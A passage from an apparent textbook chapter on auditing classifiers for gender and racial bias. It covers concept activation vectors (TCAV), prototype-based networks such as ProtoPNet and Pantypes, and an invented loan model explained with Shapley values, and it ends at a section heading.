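A skin-cancer experiment by Nicolson and colleagues shows how much the contrast set matters. They trained a network to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for clinical signs such as regular and irregular vascular structures, with 70 pictures for each. When the contrast set was random pictures, the linear classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy. When it was pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the CAVs for regular and irregular structures became more similar to each other than to the CAV for any other sign. Both had been trained against the same pictures, so both probably came to mean "has vascular structures". Nicolson and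 colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. CAVs for "woman" and "man", each trained against pictures without people, would have the same problem.

However, a relative CAV does not separate gender from its proxies. Suppose the model that approves only engineers has a layer with a single activation, which is 1 for engineers and 0 for everyone else. The average activation is 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women, so the direction from men to women is towards lower activation. Moving in that direction lowers every applicant's approval score, so the TCAV score for "woman" is 0, the most extreme value possible, even though the model has no sex column.

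This result is useful to an auditor in one respect, because TCAV picks up a proxy that a check of the sex column would miss. But she would get the same 0 from a network that worked out each applicant's sex and acted on it. She would also get a 0 if 51% of the men and 49% of the women were engineers, as long as she had enough examples to estimate the direction correctly. The score indicates which way the association runs, but not the size of the 40-point gap.

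### Concepts that overlap in activation space

The engineer example is a simple case of entanglement, in which a CAV for one concept also points towards another. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Nicolson and colleagues studied entanglement with synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, in which they controlled which attributes occurred together. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. When only triangles could be red, the two became slightly similar. When every triangle was red and nothing else was, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. Attributes that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had negative similarity,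 so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape. In the network trained on independent attributes, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the network trained on pictures where only triangles could be red, "red" scored high as well. That network made no errors on the 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so its decisions probably did not rely on colour, although red could still have had a small influence on the class score. An auditor looking at the score for "red" would have reported a bias that made no visible difference to any decision.

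Gender is an especially entangled concept. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) trained CAVs on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. The labels fall into two blocks that roughly match men and women. The CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" overlap because both are common in pictures of men, while those for "moustache" and "makeup" point in opposing directions.

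Their repair trains all the CAVs together and penalises overlap. If the rows of the matrix $C$ are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, then $CC^\top$ contains every pairwise cosine similarity, and the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}} + \alpha \,\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}}$ measures how badly the vectors fit their concepts, $I$ is the identity matrix and the second term adds up the squared overlaps. A very large $\alpha$ would give perpendicular vectors that no longer represent anything. To prevent this, Erogullari and colleagues monitor how well each CAV still separates pictures with and without its concept, and can stop training early. They can also weight selected pairs more heavily. On two networks, the CAVs became perpendicular or nearly so within 300 passes through the data and lost little of their power to separate.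 When they used the CAVs to edit pictures, the ordinary "necktie" vector could add a moustache too, while the disentangled one added a tie alone.

This repair suits a question such as whether a network responds to neckties apart from their association with men, but it can hide bias when the concept is gender itself. If a network recognises women mainly by makeup and long hair, a gender vector perpendicular to both leaves out the features through which gender affects the output, so a neutral score would be falsely reassuring. An auditor who disentangles a gender CAV should report the scores from before and after.

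Two simple checks can also help show what a CAV represents. Kim and colleagues sort pictures by their similarity to the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, and when they sorted neckties by a "model women" vector, the top three showed women wearing them. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking that the CAVs for related concepts have the expected similarities. For example, a "woman" CAV that is not clearly opposed to the "beard" CAV is suspect.

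### Layers, positions and example sets

The auditor has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the result. Kim and colleagues suggest checking how accurately the linear classifier recognises the concept in held-out pictures. Colours are easy to separate at every layer of the network they tested, while people and objects become easier to separate in later layers. A gender CAV from an early layer may therefore mostly represent colour and texture.

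Accurate CAVs can still give conflicting results at different layers. In the synthetic pictures, Nicolson and colleagues could recognise shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer they tested, yet the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next. For CAVs at two layers to be equivalent, pushing the earlier layer's activations along its CAV must have the same effect, for every input, as pushing the later layer's activations along the other. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the function between the layers is linear apart from a part that repeats exactly along the CAV. Ordinary networks are very unlikely to satisfy that condition, so the test at each layer measures sensitivity to a slightly different concept.

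They measured how consistent the layers were by scoring each pair of concept and class from 0 to 1. A pair scores 0 when half the layers put the concept above the chance level and half below, and 1 when all the layers agree. The average was 0.84 on the synthetic pictures and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But 23% of the pairs on the synthetic pictures and 14% on ImageNet scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest. They advise computing CAVs at several layers. If a gender score is above the chance level at one layer and below it at another, and the CAVs are equally accurate, the auditor has no good reason to prefer either layer's result.

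A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures, because many image networks encode position. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with a class for striped triangles on the left. CAVs from stripes on the left scored high for that class, while the scores of CAVs from stripes on the right often could not be distinguished from chance. A gender CAV built from centred portraits may similarly be of little use for testing how the network treats a person at the edge of a street scene. The auditor can check whether a CAV depends on position by arranging its entries on the layer's grid and computing the length of the vector at each position. She can also flip the example pictures at random, which made the CAVs for rulers and dark picture borders more accurate in the skin-cancer experiment.

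In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues changed the source of the examples instead. They trained CAVs for 32 concepts, including "ceiling" and "box", on one scene classifier, using pictures first from the ADE20k dataset and then from Pascal. The CAVs detected their concepts well in both datasets, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, meaning they were close to perpendicular on average.

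Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets do. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. The vectors likely also differ because many directions can separate two sets of pictures almost equally well. The experiment compared vectors, not TCAV scores, and two quite different vectors can give the same signs and therefore the same score. Even so, the finding makes a gender result from a single collection of faces hard to rely on. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data, and it would also be sensible to repeat the audit with another collection.

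They also question whether networks use the concepts at all. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network learned to recognise toilets and used them to recognise bathrooms, which is implausible if toilets are harder to learn. They measured learnability with average precision, adjusted so that rare and common concepts are comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a standard collection and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers explain with them. For birds, the medians were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

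For an audit, the relevant comparison is how easily gender can be recognised relative to the class it is supposed to explain. Gender may well be easier to recognise than "nurse" in a clear portrait, but harder than "apron" in a picture that shows only a torso. Held-out accuracy on pictures like those in the class shows which case applies. Low accuracy is a reason to reject a CAV, but high accuracy does not validate the TCAV score, because a concept that is easy to learn may still play no part in the model's decision.

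### Classifier normals that miss the concept

A linear classifier's normal is the direction that best separates two sets of activations, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes them. Suppose a layer's first activation is higher by 1, on average, for photographs of women than for photographs of men, while the second has the same average for both. Within each group, both activations have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because lighting affects both. The best linear classifier subtracts part of the second activation from the first to cancel the noise they share. Its normal is proportional to (1, −0.8), or (0.78, −0.62) at length 1, while the concept's direction is (1, 0).

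If the "nurse" score depends only on the second activation, with a gradient of (0, 1) for every photograph, then its true sensitivity is zero, because changing a man's activations to a woman's does not change the second activation. But the classifier's normal gives a derivative of −0.62 for every photograph and a TCAV score of 0. The auditor would wrongly report that being a woman consistently lowers the network's "nurse" score. Repeated runs would give the same result, and it would pass the significance test.

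Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, explain the problem and propose a different estimate. Let $A$ be the matrix of activations, one row per picture, and $t$ the vector of concept labels, +1 or −1. A typical classifier predicts labels from activations, whereas a pattern-based CAV predicts activations from labels:

$$\text{classifier: } \min_{v,b} \lVert t - Av - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2 \qquad\quad \text{pattern: } \min_{v,b} \lVert A - t v^\top - b \rVert^2 .$$

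When the labels take only two values, the pattern solution points along the difference between the average activations with the concept and without it. It has no settings to tune and is quick to compute. In the example it gives (1, 0), apart from sampling error. Pahde and colleagues ran a two-dimensional simulation of a model whose output doesn't depend on the concept. The sensitivity computed with a classifier's normal changed with the angle of the noise, while the pattern-based CAV correctly gave zero at every angle.

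They then tested real networks on three datasets where they knew the concept's direction: skin photographs with added timestamps, hand X-rays they had brightened, and synthetic birds. The pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined. On the birds, where a single body part defined each class, they measured how far the scores were from 0.5, so a score of 0 counted as much as a score of 1. The pattern-based CAV reached the maximum distance on three networks, while the classifiers' normals fell short on two. Pahde and colleagues still recommend an ordinary classifier for detecting whether a concept is present.

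This repair is worth making by default for gender and race, but it doesn't reduce entanglement. Erogullari and colleagues were using pattern-based CAVs when they found the overlap between beards and neckties. The difference between the average photograph of a woman and the average photograph of a man includes every attribute correlated with gender.

### Smooth votes in place of signs

A CAV comes from a finite sample, so it contains random error. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves under mild assumptions that the CAV's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Ten times as many examples cut the variance to a tenth, and the variance of the derivative for any one picture falls at the same rate. Experiments in the paper confirmed the pattern for CAVs on images, text and tables, including "male" and "female"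 concepts in a network that predicts income from census records.

The variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off above zero, and Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an auditor could get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They attribute this to inputs whose true derivative is at or near zero. Any error in the CAV, however small, can flip the sign of such a derivative, and because all the inputs share one CAV, the flips don't cancel out. They propose dividing the random examples among $s$ runs of modest size and averaging the scores, which makes the variance fall in proportion to $1/s$.

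Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, change the score instead. Each picture casts a vote between 0 and 1, and a derivative close to zero counts as roughly one half. For a picture with gradient $z_i$ and derivative $S_i$, the calculation is

$$\tau_i^2 = z_i^\top \Sigma z_i, \qquad t_i = \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi(\kappa\, t_i).$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the CAV, which describes how its entries would vary if the auditor drew the examples again, so $\tau_i$ is the standard error of the picture's derivative. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the votes divide between 0 and 1, and a very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score.

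Schnoor and colleagues derive two choices for the constant $\kappa$. With the first, $\alpha^\dagger$ ($\kappa = 1$), each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior information about the derivative. With the second, $\alpha^*$ ($\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$), the score needs only one CAV but has the same expected value as an average over $s$ runs, and its variance is no larger.

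In the example of the four nurses, suppose that each entry of the CAV has an independent standard error of 0.5. With $\kappa = 1$, the votes for photographs A to D are 0.96, 0.36, 0.70 and 0.96, and the score is 0.75. Setting $\kappa = 0.5$, which matches five runs, moves every vote closer to one half and lowers the score to 0.67. Photograph B no longer counts as a firm "no", which is reasonable because its derivative is −0.2 with a standard error of 0.56.

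A and D get identical votes, although A's derivative is five times as large, because D's gradient is A's divided by five and dividing by $\tau_i$ removes the difference. The smooth score depends on the derivative's size only relative to the sampling error, so it measures confidence about the sign. It makes a gender score more reproducible, but the auditor still can't tell from it how much gender matters.

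The two papers give opposite advice on how to use a fixed number of examples. Schnoor and colleagues train one CAV on all of them, arguing that dividing them makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. By their formula, if a picture's true derivative is two standard errors above zero when all the examples are used together, its expected vote under ordinary TCAV is 0.98. Dividing the same examples into 25 runs lowers the average to 0.66 for the same network. A modest dependence on gender could therefore look almost neutral just because the examples were divided, and scores from audits with different run sizes are not comparable.

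Wenkmann and Garreau are right about the ordinary score, because a single run may be almost random for a neutral concept. If the auditor can estimate $\Sigma$, the smooth score is better. In tests on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten species, $\alpha^*$ had the lowest variance and ordinary TCAV the highest. The ranking of the attributes barely changed, so an auditor who only wants to know whether gender ranks above hair colour gains little.

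### Building a direction for gender or race

The bird tests also revealed an error that smoothing cannot correct. An attribute such as a wing colour is common in some species and rare in others, so the difference between all birds with it and all birds without it partly reflects their species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore built a second reference direction by taking the difference within each species and averaging over species. The share of positive derivatives could differ considerably between the two directions. Using more examples reduced the random error and made the gap between the directions easier to see.

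Gender has the same structure, with occupations in place of species. A woman-against-man CAV from the doctor and nurse pictures in the Grad-CAM example, for instance, would contain a good deal of uniform. An auditor could borrow the bird method and compute

$$v \propto \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \bigl(\bar{a}_{\text{woman},\,j} - \bar{a}_{\text{man},\,j}\bigr),$$

where $\bar{a}_{\text{woman},\,j}$ is the average activation for women in occupation $j$, and $J$ is the number of occupations. This is a pattern-based relative CAV with occupation held constant. For gender and race, it is probably the most valuable of the repairs, because the likeliest error is a direction that represents something correlated with the group, and neither more runs nor smoother votes will change that. It also removes occupation from the comparison without forcing the vector to be perpendicular to anything.

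Balancing the examples requires pictures of both women and men in every occupation, and the auditor can only balance attributes that somebody has labelled. For race, the auditor should also balance the source of the photographs, since pictures of different groups may come from different websites with different cameras and lighting. Balancing also conflicts with the advice of Ramaswamy and colleagues to use examples that resemble the training data, because a balanced set won't resemble a training set in which most nurses are women. A workable compromise is to match the style and cropping of the training pictures while balancing the occupations.

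Choosing what to balance is partly a judgement about fairness. Holding uniforms constant seems right if the question is whether the network responds to women as such. Holding hair and makeup constant is harder to defend, because a network that gives people lower scores for looking feminine is discriminating by gender under most definitions.

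## How prototypes explain a prediction

TCAV can test only the concepts an auditor thinks to collect examples of. A prototype explanation doesn't require the auditor to choose concepts, because it consists of a known case that the new one resembles, such as an earlier loan applicant or a patch of a training photograph. Some researchers select prototypes, or representative cases, to summarise a dataset, while others build networks that classify every input by its similarity to prototypes learned in training.

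### Prototypes and criticisms that summarise data

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, developed MMD-critic, which selects prototypes that together resemble the whole dataset. It needs a measure of similarity $k(x,y)$, such as $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For $n$ cases and a set $S$ of prototypes, the method maximises

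$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j).$$

The first term rewards prototypes that are similar to many cases, and the second penalises prototypes that are similar to one another. Maximising $J$ minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (the "MMD" in the name) between the prototypes and the full data.

The method adds one prototype at a time, choosing whichever raises $J$ most. Under some conditions, this greedy choice has the same 63% guarantee as the selection of anchors. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title as the paper, gives one set of sufficient conditions. For 100 cases, it requires the similarity between any two different cases to be below about one millionth. When similarity is measured this narrowly, each case resembles only itself, so prototypes are of little use as a summary.

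A small group can easily end up with no prototype. Suppose 4% of applicants belong to a minority, and similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between them. If a share $q$ of the prototypes comes from the minority, $J$ is $2(q-0.04)^2$ below its maximum. With ten prototypes, $q$ can be 0 or 0.1, and 0 is closer to 0.04, so the method picks ten members of the majority. It doesn't pick a minority applicant until the thirteenth prototype.

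Kim, Khanna and Koyejo therefore add "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. The method finds them with the function

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} k(x,x_j),$$

which is positive where the data contain more cases like $x$ than the prototypes suggest, and negative where they contain fewer. It looks for large values of either sign, plus a term that favours variety. With ten majority prototypes in the example, $w$ is 0.04 for a minority applicant and −0.04 for a majority one. A single criticism could therefore come from either group, but if the user asks for two, the variety term forces one to come from the minority. In photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in costumes.

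Another solution is to weight the prototypes. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) introduces ProtoDash, an algorithm that allows unequal weights and needs no extra conditions on the similarities. However, its objective lacks the submodularity behind the 63% guarantee. In the example, two prototypes with weights 0.96 and 0.04 would match the data exactly.

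None of these methods needs to query the model under audit, so if the summary of a bank's past applicants contains no women, that is a finding about the data rather than the model. To learn about the model, an auditor could separately summarise the applicants it approves and those it refuses, then compare the two summaries.

### From similarity to a decision

The simplest prototype classifier gives each case the class of its most similar prototype. For example, a classifier might have one "approve" prototype and one "deny" prototype, and measure similarity as $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the applicant and the prototype. An applicant at a squared distance of 0.5 from the "approve" prototype and 1.2 from the "deny" prototype has similarities of 0.61 and 0.30, so the classifier approves the applicant.

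His explanation would be the "approve" prototype, perhaps with the "deny" prototype beside it for contrast. Each is a whole applicant with an income, debts and a sex, and the viewer has to guess which of these counted. Suppose that the applicant and the "approve" prototype are men, the "deny" prototype is a woman, and the distances break down like this:

| Prototype | Income | Debt | Sex | Squared distance | Similarity |
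|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Deny | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.30 |

The classifier approves the man because of his sex. Without the sex column, his squared distances would be 0.5 from the "approve" prototype and 0.4 from the "deny" one, and the classifier would refuse him. It does refuse a woman with the same income and debt, whose squared distances are 1.3 and 0.4. Someone who saw only the two prototypes could easily credit the man's approval to his income.

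This is the main weakness of prototypes for fairness work. If the data is a table and the distance is simple, the auditor can fix it by adding up the columns separately, as above. This fix doesn't work for distances between a neural network's internal activations, because they have no such columns.

### Networks that classify by prototypical parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the best-known network of this kind, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. Ordinary convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of activation vectors, each describing one region. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length. The network compares it with every vector $z$ in the grid and keeps the best match:

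$$g_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last layer multiplies each of these similarities by a weight and adds them up to get a score for each species. There are ten prototypes per species, so a full explanation lists up to 2,000 comparisons, although most readers would look only at the few with the highest scores. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against a prototypical head of its species, and its wing scored 4.4 against a prototypical wing.

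Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns the convolutional layers and the prototypes together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j \in P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2 - \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\notin P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2 .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong predictions, $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the true class of picture $i$, and $z$ ranges over that picture's regions. The second term pulls at least one region of each picture towards a prototype of its own class, and the third pushes all its regions away from the prototypes of other classes. During this stage the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class.

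The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest activation vector from a training picture of the same class, so that each prototype corresponds to a real patch that people can look at. The third stage adjusts only the last layer and pushes its negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it is not a woodpecker".

A heatmap marks a region of the image, and ProtoPNet also shows the training patch that the region resembles. ProtoPNet uses this comparison to calculate its prediction, whereas LIME or SHAP would reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Switching to ProtoPNet lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and accuracy rose on two of the six underlying networks.

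The term that separates the classes matters for fairness because it favours prototypes that are common in one class and rare in the others. In the doctor and nurse photographs from the Grad-CAM experiment, nearly all the nurses were women, so a patch of long hair could separate the classes about as well as a patch of uniform. A ProtoPNet trained on those pictures might well show its gender bias in a "nurse" prototype made of hair. An auditor could then object to that specific prototype without having chosen gender as a concept in advance.

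### Which trait made the patches similar

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based models, gives the usual reasons for considering ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is simple, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. But an opaque convolutional network still determines which patches count as similar.

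Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) showed in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* that a viewer can badly misread a prototype. They trained a ProtoPNet on the same birds and made copies of the photographs, each with one trait changed (hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture). They measured a trait's importance by how much changing it reduced the similarity to the prototype at the same position in the picture. To calculate a trait's overall importance for a prototype, they averaged these reductions over all training pictures, giving more weight to pictures that resembled the prototype.

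One prototype appeared to represent webbed feet, but hue mattered most and shape very little, and the pictures of other species that matched it best had red feet. Another looked like a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its best matches were birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much the same to a human viewer, yet one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

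The same ambiguity would be more serious in a hiring model that matched a candidate's face to a prototype of a successful employee. The match might depend on skin tone, hair, a smile or the lighting. Nauta and colleagues' tests could help with lighting and colour, but an image filter can't remove a trait like "looks female". To test for that, an auditor would need realistic edited faces, or a gender CAV for the layer where the network compares patches. The filter tests also overlap somewhat, since smoothing away texture can alter shape. Nobody knows which visual features the prototypes in the study really depend on, so the best check was to look at the pictures that matched them.

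### Explaining a model that is already in use

ProtoPNet explains only its own predictions. If a bank already uses another classifier, a ProtoPNet trained on the same data is a separate model and may reach its predictions in a different way. A regulator would therefore learn little from it about why the bank's classifier refused someone.

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) presents KMEx, a method that stays closer to the original model. It keeps the trained network up to its last internal layer, groups each class's activations into clusters, and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. A new case gets the class of the nearest prototype. KMEx matched the accuracy of the original networks, but Gautam and colleagues state that the result is another model, which computes its predictions differently. An auditor can use KMEx to study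 which cases the original network places close together, but not to find bias in the weights of the original final layer, which KMEx discards.

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, leave the predictions unchanged. Their method works on image networks that end by averaging the activations over all positions and applying one linear layer. Let $v$ be the averaged activations and $A$ the weights of that layer, so the class scores are $Av$. EPIC multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix $U$ and corrects the weights to match:

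$$(AU^{-1})(Uv) = Av.$$

It trains $U$ so that each new channel responds to something distinct. Each channel's prototypes are the five training images that activate it most. To explain a prediction, it shows the channels that contribute most to the predicted class. On ImageNet, the standard network ResNet-50 kept its accuracy of 80.8%, while an earlier method that modified the network's final part reached 67.8%.

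EPIC is the better choice for auditing an existing image classifier if the auditor can get the training images and the network has the right final layers. It does not work on a bank's boosted trees. The channels contribute to the prediction, but the five images only illustrate them, so a viewer still has to work out what the images have in common. If all five showed women in scrubs, the viewer could not tell from them whether the channel responds to women or to scrubs.

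### Demographic diversity among prototypes

If most prototypes come from the majority group, the explanations for everyone else consist of cases unlike their own. A Black woman whose photograph a network misclassifies might find that the closest prototype is a photograph of a white man. She couldn't tell whether the network had detected a relevant resemblance or had no closer prototype.

Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2024), in *Pantypes*, tried to spread prototypes more widely. They started from ProtoVAE, a prototype network with a decoder that can draw each prototype as an image. ProtoVAE's training keeps the prototypes of a class perpendicular to one another, but perpendicular vectors can still all lie in one small region of the data. *Pantypes* replaces that requirement with a penalty on small volumes:

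$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vol}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(\Phi_k^\top\Phi_k)}},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and the columns of $\Phi_k$ are the prototypes of class $k$. The square root is the volume of the box with slanted sides that these vectors span. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 span an area of 1 and incur a penalty of 1. If both have length 3, the area is 9 and the penalty falls to 1/9, so training pushes the prototypes apart. With strong enough scaling, it pushes unnecessary ones outside the data altogether. Kjærsgaard and colleagues suggest deleting any prototype that isn't the closest one for at least one training image. A prototype for a very small group would survive this test.

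They tested the method on UTK Face, a collection of about 20,000 face photographs labelled by sex and race. To measure demographic diversity, they found the test photograph nearest to each prototype, noted the person's race and computed the entropy of each race's share, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. Entropy is zero when all prototypes fall in the same group and highest when all groups have equal shares.

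| Measure | ProtoVAE | Pantypes |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic diversity (entropy) | 1.26 | 1.43 |
| Accuracy, everyone (%) | 95.08 | 95.42 |
| Accuracy, white men (%) | 96.35 | 95.21 |
| Accuracy, Black women (%) | 91.67 | 94.90 |
| Accuracy gap (percentage points) | 4.69 | 0.32 |

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.26 corresponds to about 3.5 equally common groups and 1.43 to about 4.2, which is a modest increase. The fairness gap in accuracy shrank much more, mostly because accuracy rose by 3.2 points for Black women, who make up 9% of the data. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points for white men, who make up 23%.

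These are averages of three runs on one dataset, and the comparison covers only two groups. The comparison also doesn't show that a better racial mix of prototypes caused the smaller gap, since the new penalty changed how the whole network learned. Kjærsgaard and colleagues point out that the penalty makes prototypes visually varied, but not necessarily demographically varied. If backgrounds and poses vary more than skin tone does, the prototypes may differ mainly in background and pose. The researchers used cropped and aligned faces to reduce this risk.

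Counting the prototypes from each group can also mislead because some prototypes may never affect a prediction. Gautam and colleagues found such prototypes in most existing prototype networks. A network could include several Black women among its prototypes but classify every photograph using only the other prototypes. An auditor should count how often each prototype determines a prediction, separately for each group.

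### Spurious signals and the removal of prototypes

A spurious signal is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection with the task. Prototype networks can learn such patterns as readily as other networks. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses image artefacts that become prototypes for skin lesions. Its network, CausalProto, has two branches, each with its own prototypes. One branch is meant for signs of disease and the other for artefacts, and a penalty discourages them from sharing information. To make a diagnosis, the network combines the disease features with each artefact prototype in turn and averages the predictions, so that the result does not depend on any particular artefact.

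On a collection of 10,015 skin images, balanced accuracy (the average over diagnoses) was 80.5%, compared with 71.0% for ProtoPNet. The purity of the disease prototypes, which measures how consistently a prototype goes with one diagnosis, was 0.82, compared with 0.52. Higher purity is weak evidence that the artefacts are gone, and less convincing than the gain in accuracy, because a prototype of a ruler that appeared only beside melanomas would be perfectly pure.

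The CausalProto experiments did not test demographic bias, and the method would not easily carry over to it. CausalProto separates the branches without any labels for the artefacts, so nothing ensures that information about sex or skin colour ends up in the artefact branch. *KINDER* (2026) does deal with protected groups, but it uses prototypes of those groups to erase demographic information from a network's internal representation, not to explain predictions.

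People can also remove suspect prototypes by hand. *ProtoExplorer* (de Leeuw den Bouter, Lloret Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets forensic experts inspect, delete and replace the prototypes of a network that detects faked videos. Automatic training had produced prototypes that were too similar and clustered on certain parts of the face, even after the team adjusted the training penalties and added more prototypes. After each edit, the tool retrains only the last layer, which takes seconds, and shows how the network's accuracy changed.

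Feature attribution offers no edit as direct as deleting a prototype, because deleting a bar from a LIME chart does not change the model. But deleting a prototype does not change the earlier layers, and the retrained last layer can shift its weight to another prototype linked to the same trait. If an auditor deletes a "nurse" prototype that shows long hair, she should measure the fairness gap again, since a prototype that shows earrings may have taken its place.

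## One biased loan model explained four ways

SHAP, Anchors, TCAV and prototypes can explain the same decision quite differently, and a loan model small enough to work out by hand shows why. The model and its applicants are invented. Equal numbers of women and men apply, and the model reads two columns. The first, $q$, is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for anyone else. The second, $z$, is 1 for an applicant who has taken a career break. Half of each group is qualified, and 60% of women and 20% of men have taken a break. Within each group, qualification and career breaks are independent. The score is

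$$s = 2q - 3z - 1,$$

and the bank approves anyone whose score is positive. The data also contain a sex column, which the model never reads.

| $q$ | $z$ | Score | Decision | Per 100 women | Per 100 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | refuse | 30 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | refuse | 20 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | −4 | refuse | 30 | 10 |

The bank approves 20% of women and 40% of men. Since the groups are equally qualified, the whole 20-point gap comes from the career break, which is a proxy for sex. The decision to explain is the refusal of a woman with $q=1$ and $z=1$.

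### Two Shapley values for one refusal

The model approves 30% of all applicants, so its average output is 0.3, and its output for this woman is 0. SHAP divides the difference of −0.3 among her three features. Researchers define $v(S)$, the expected output given only the features in $S$, in two ways:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

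Here $f$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, $x_S$ contains her values for the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ contains a random applicant's values for the rest. The interventional version puts her values into other people's applications, which breaks the correlation between sex and career breaks. The conditional version preserves that correlation by averaging over real applicants who share her values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give the same result only when the features are independent.

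Given only that she is a woman, the interventional expectation is still 0.3, because the model ignores the sex column. The conditional expectation is 0.2, the approval rate for women. Given that she is a qualified woman, the two are 0.6 and 0.4. For every other set of features they are equal. The conditional calculation goes through all six orders of revealing her features:

| Order | Sex | Career break | Qualification |
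|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, qualification, break | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Sex, break, qualification | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Qualification, sex, break | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Qualification, break, sex | 0 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Break, sex, qualification | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Break, qualification, sex | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| **Conditional average** | **−0.067** | **−0.367** | **+0.133** |
| **Interventional average** | **0** | **−0.45** | **+0.15** |

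As in the engineer example, sex gets a score in the conditional version only when it comes before its proxy.

### Which version suits an audit

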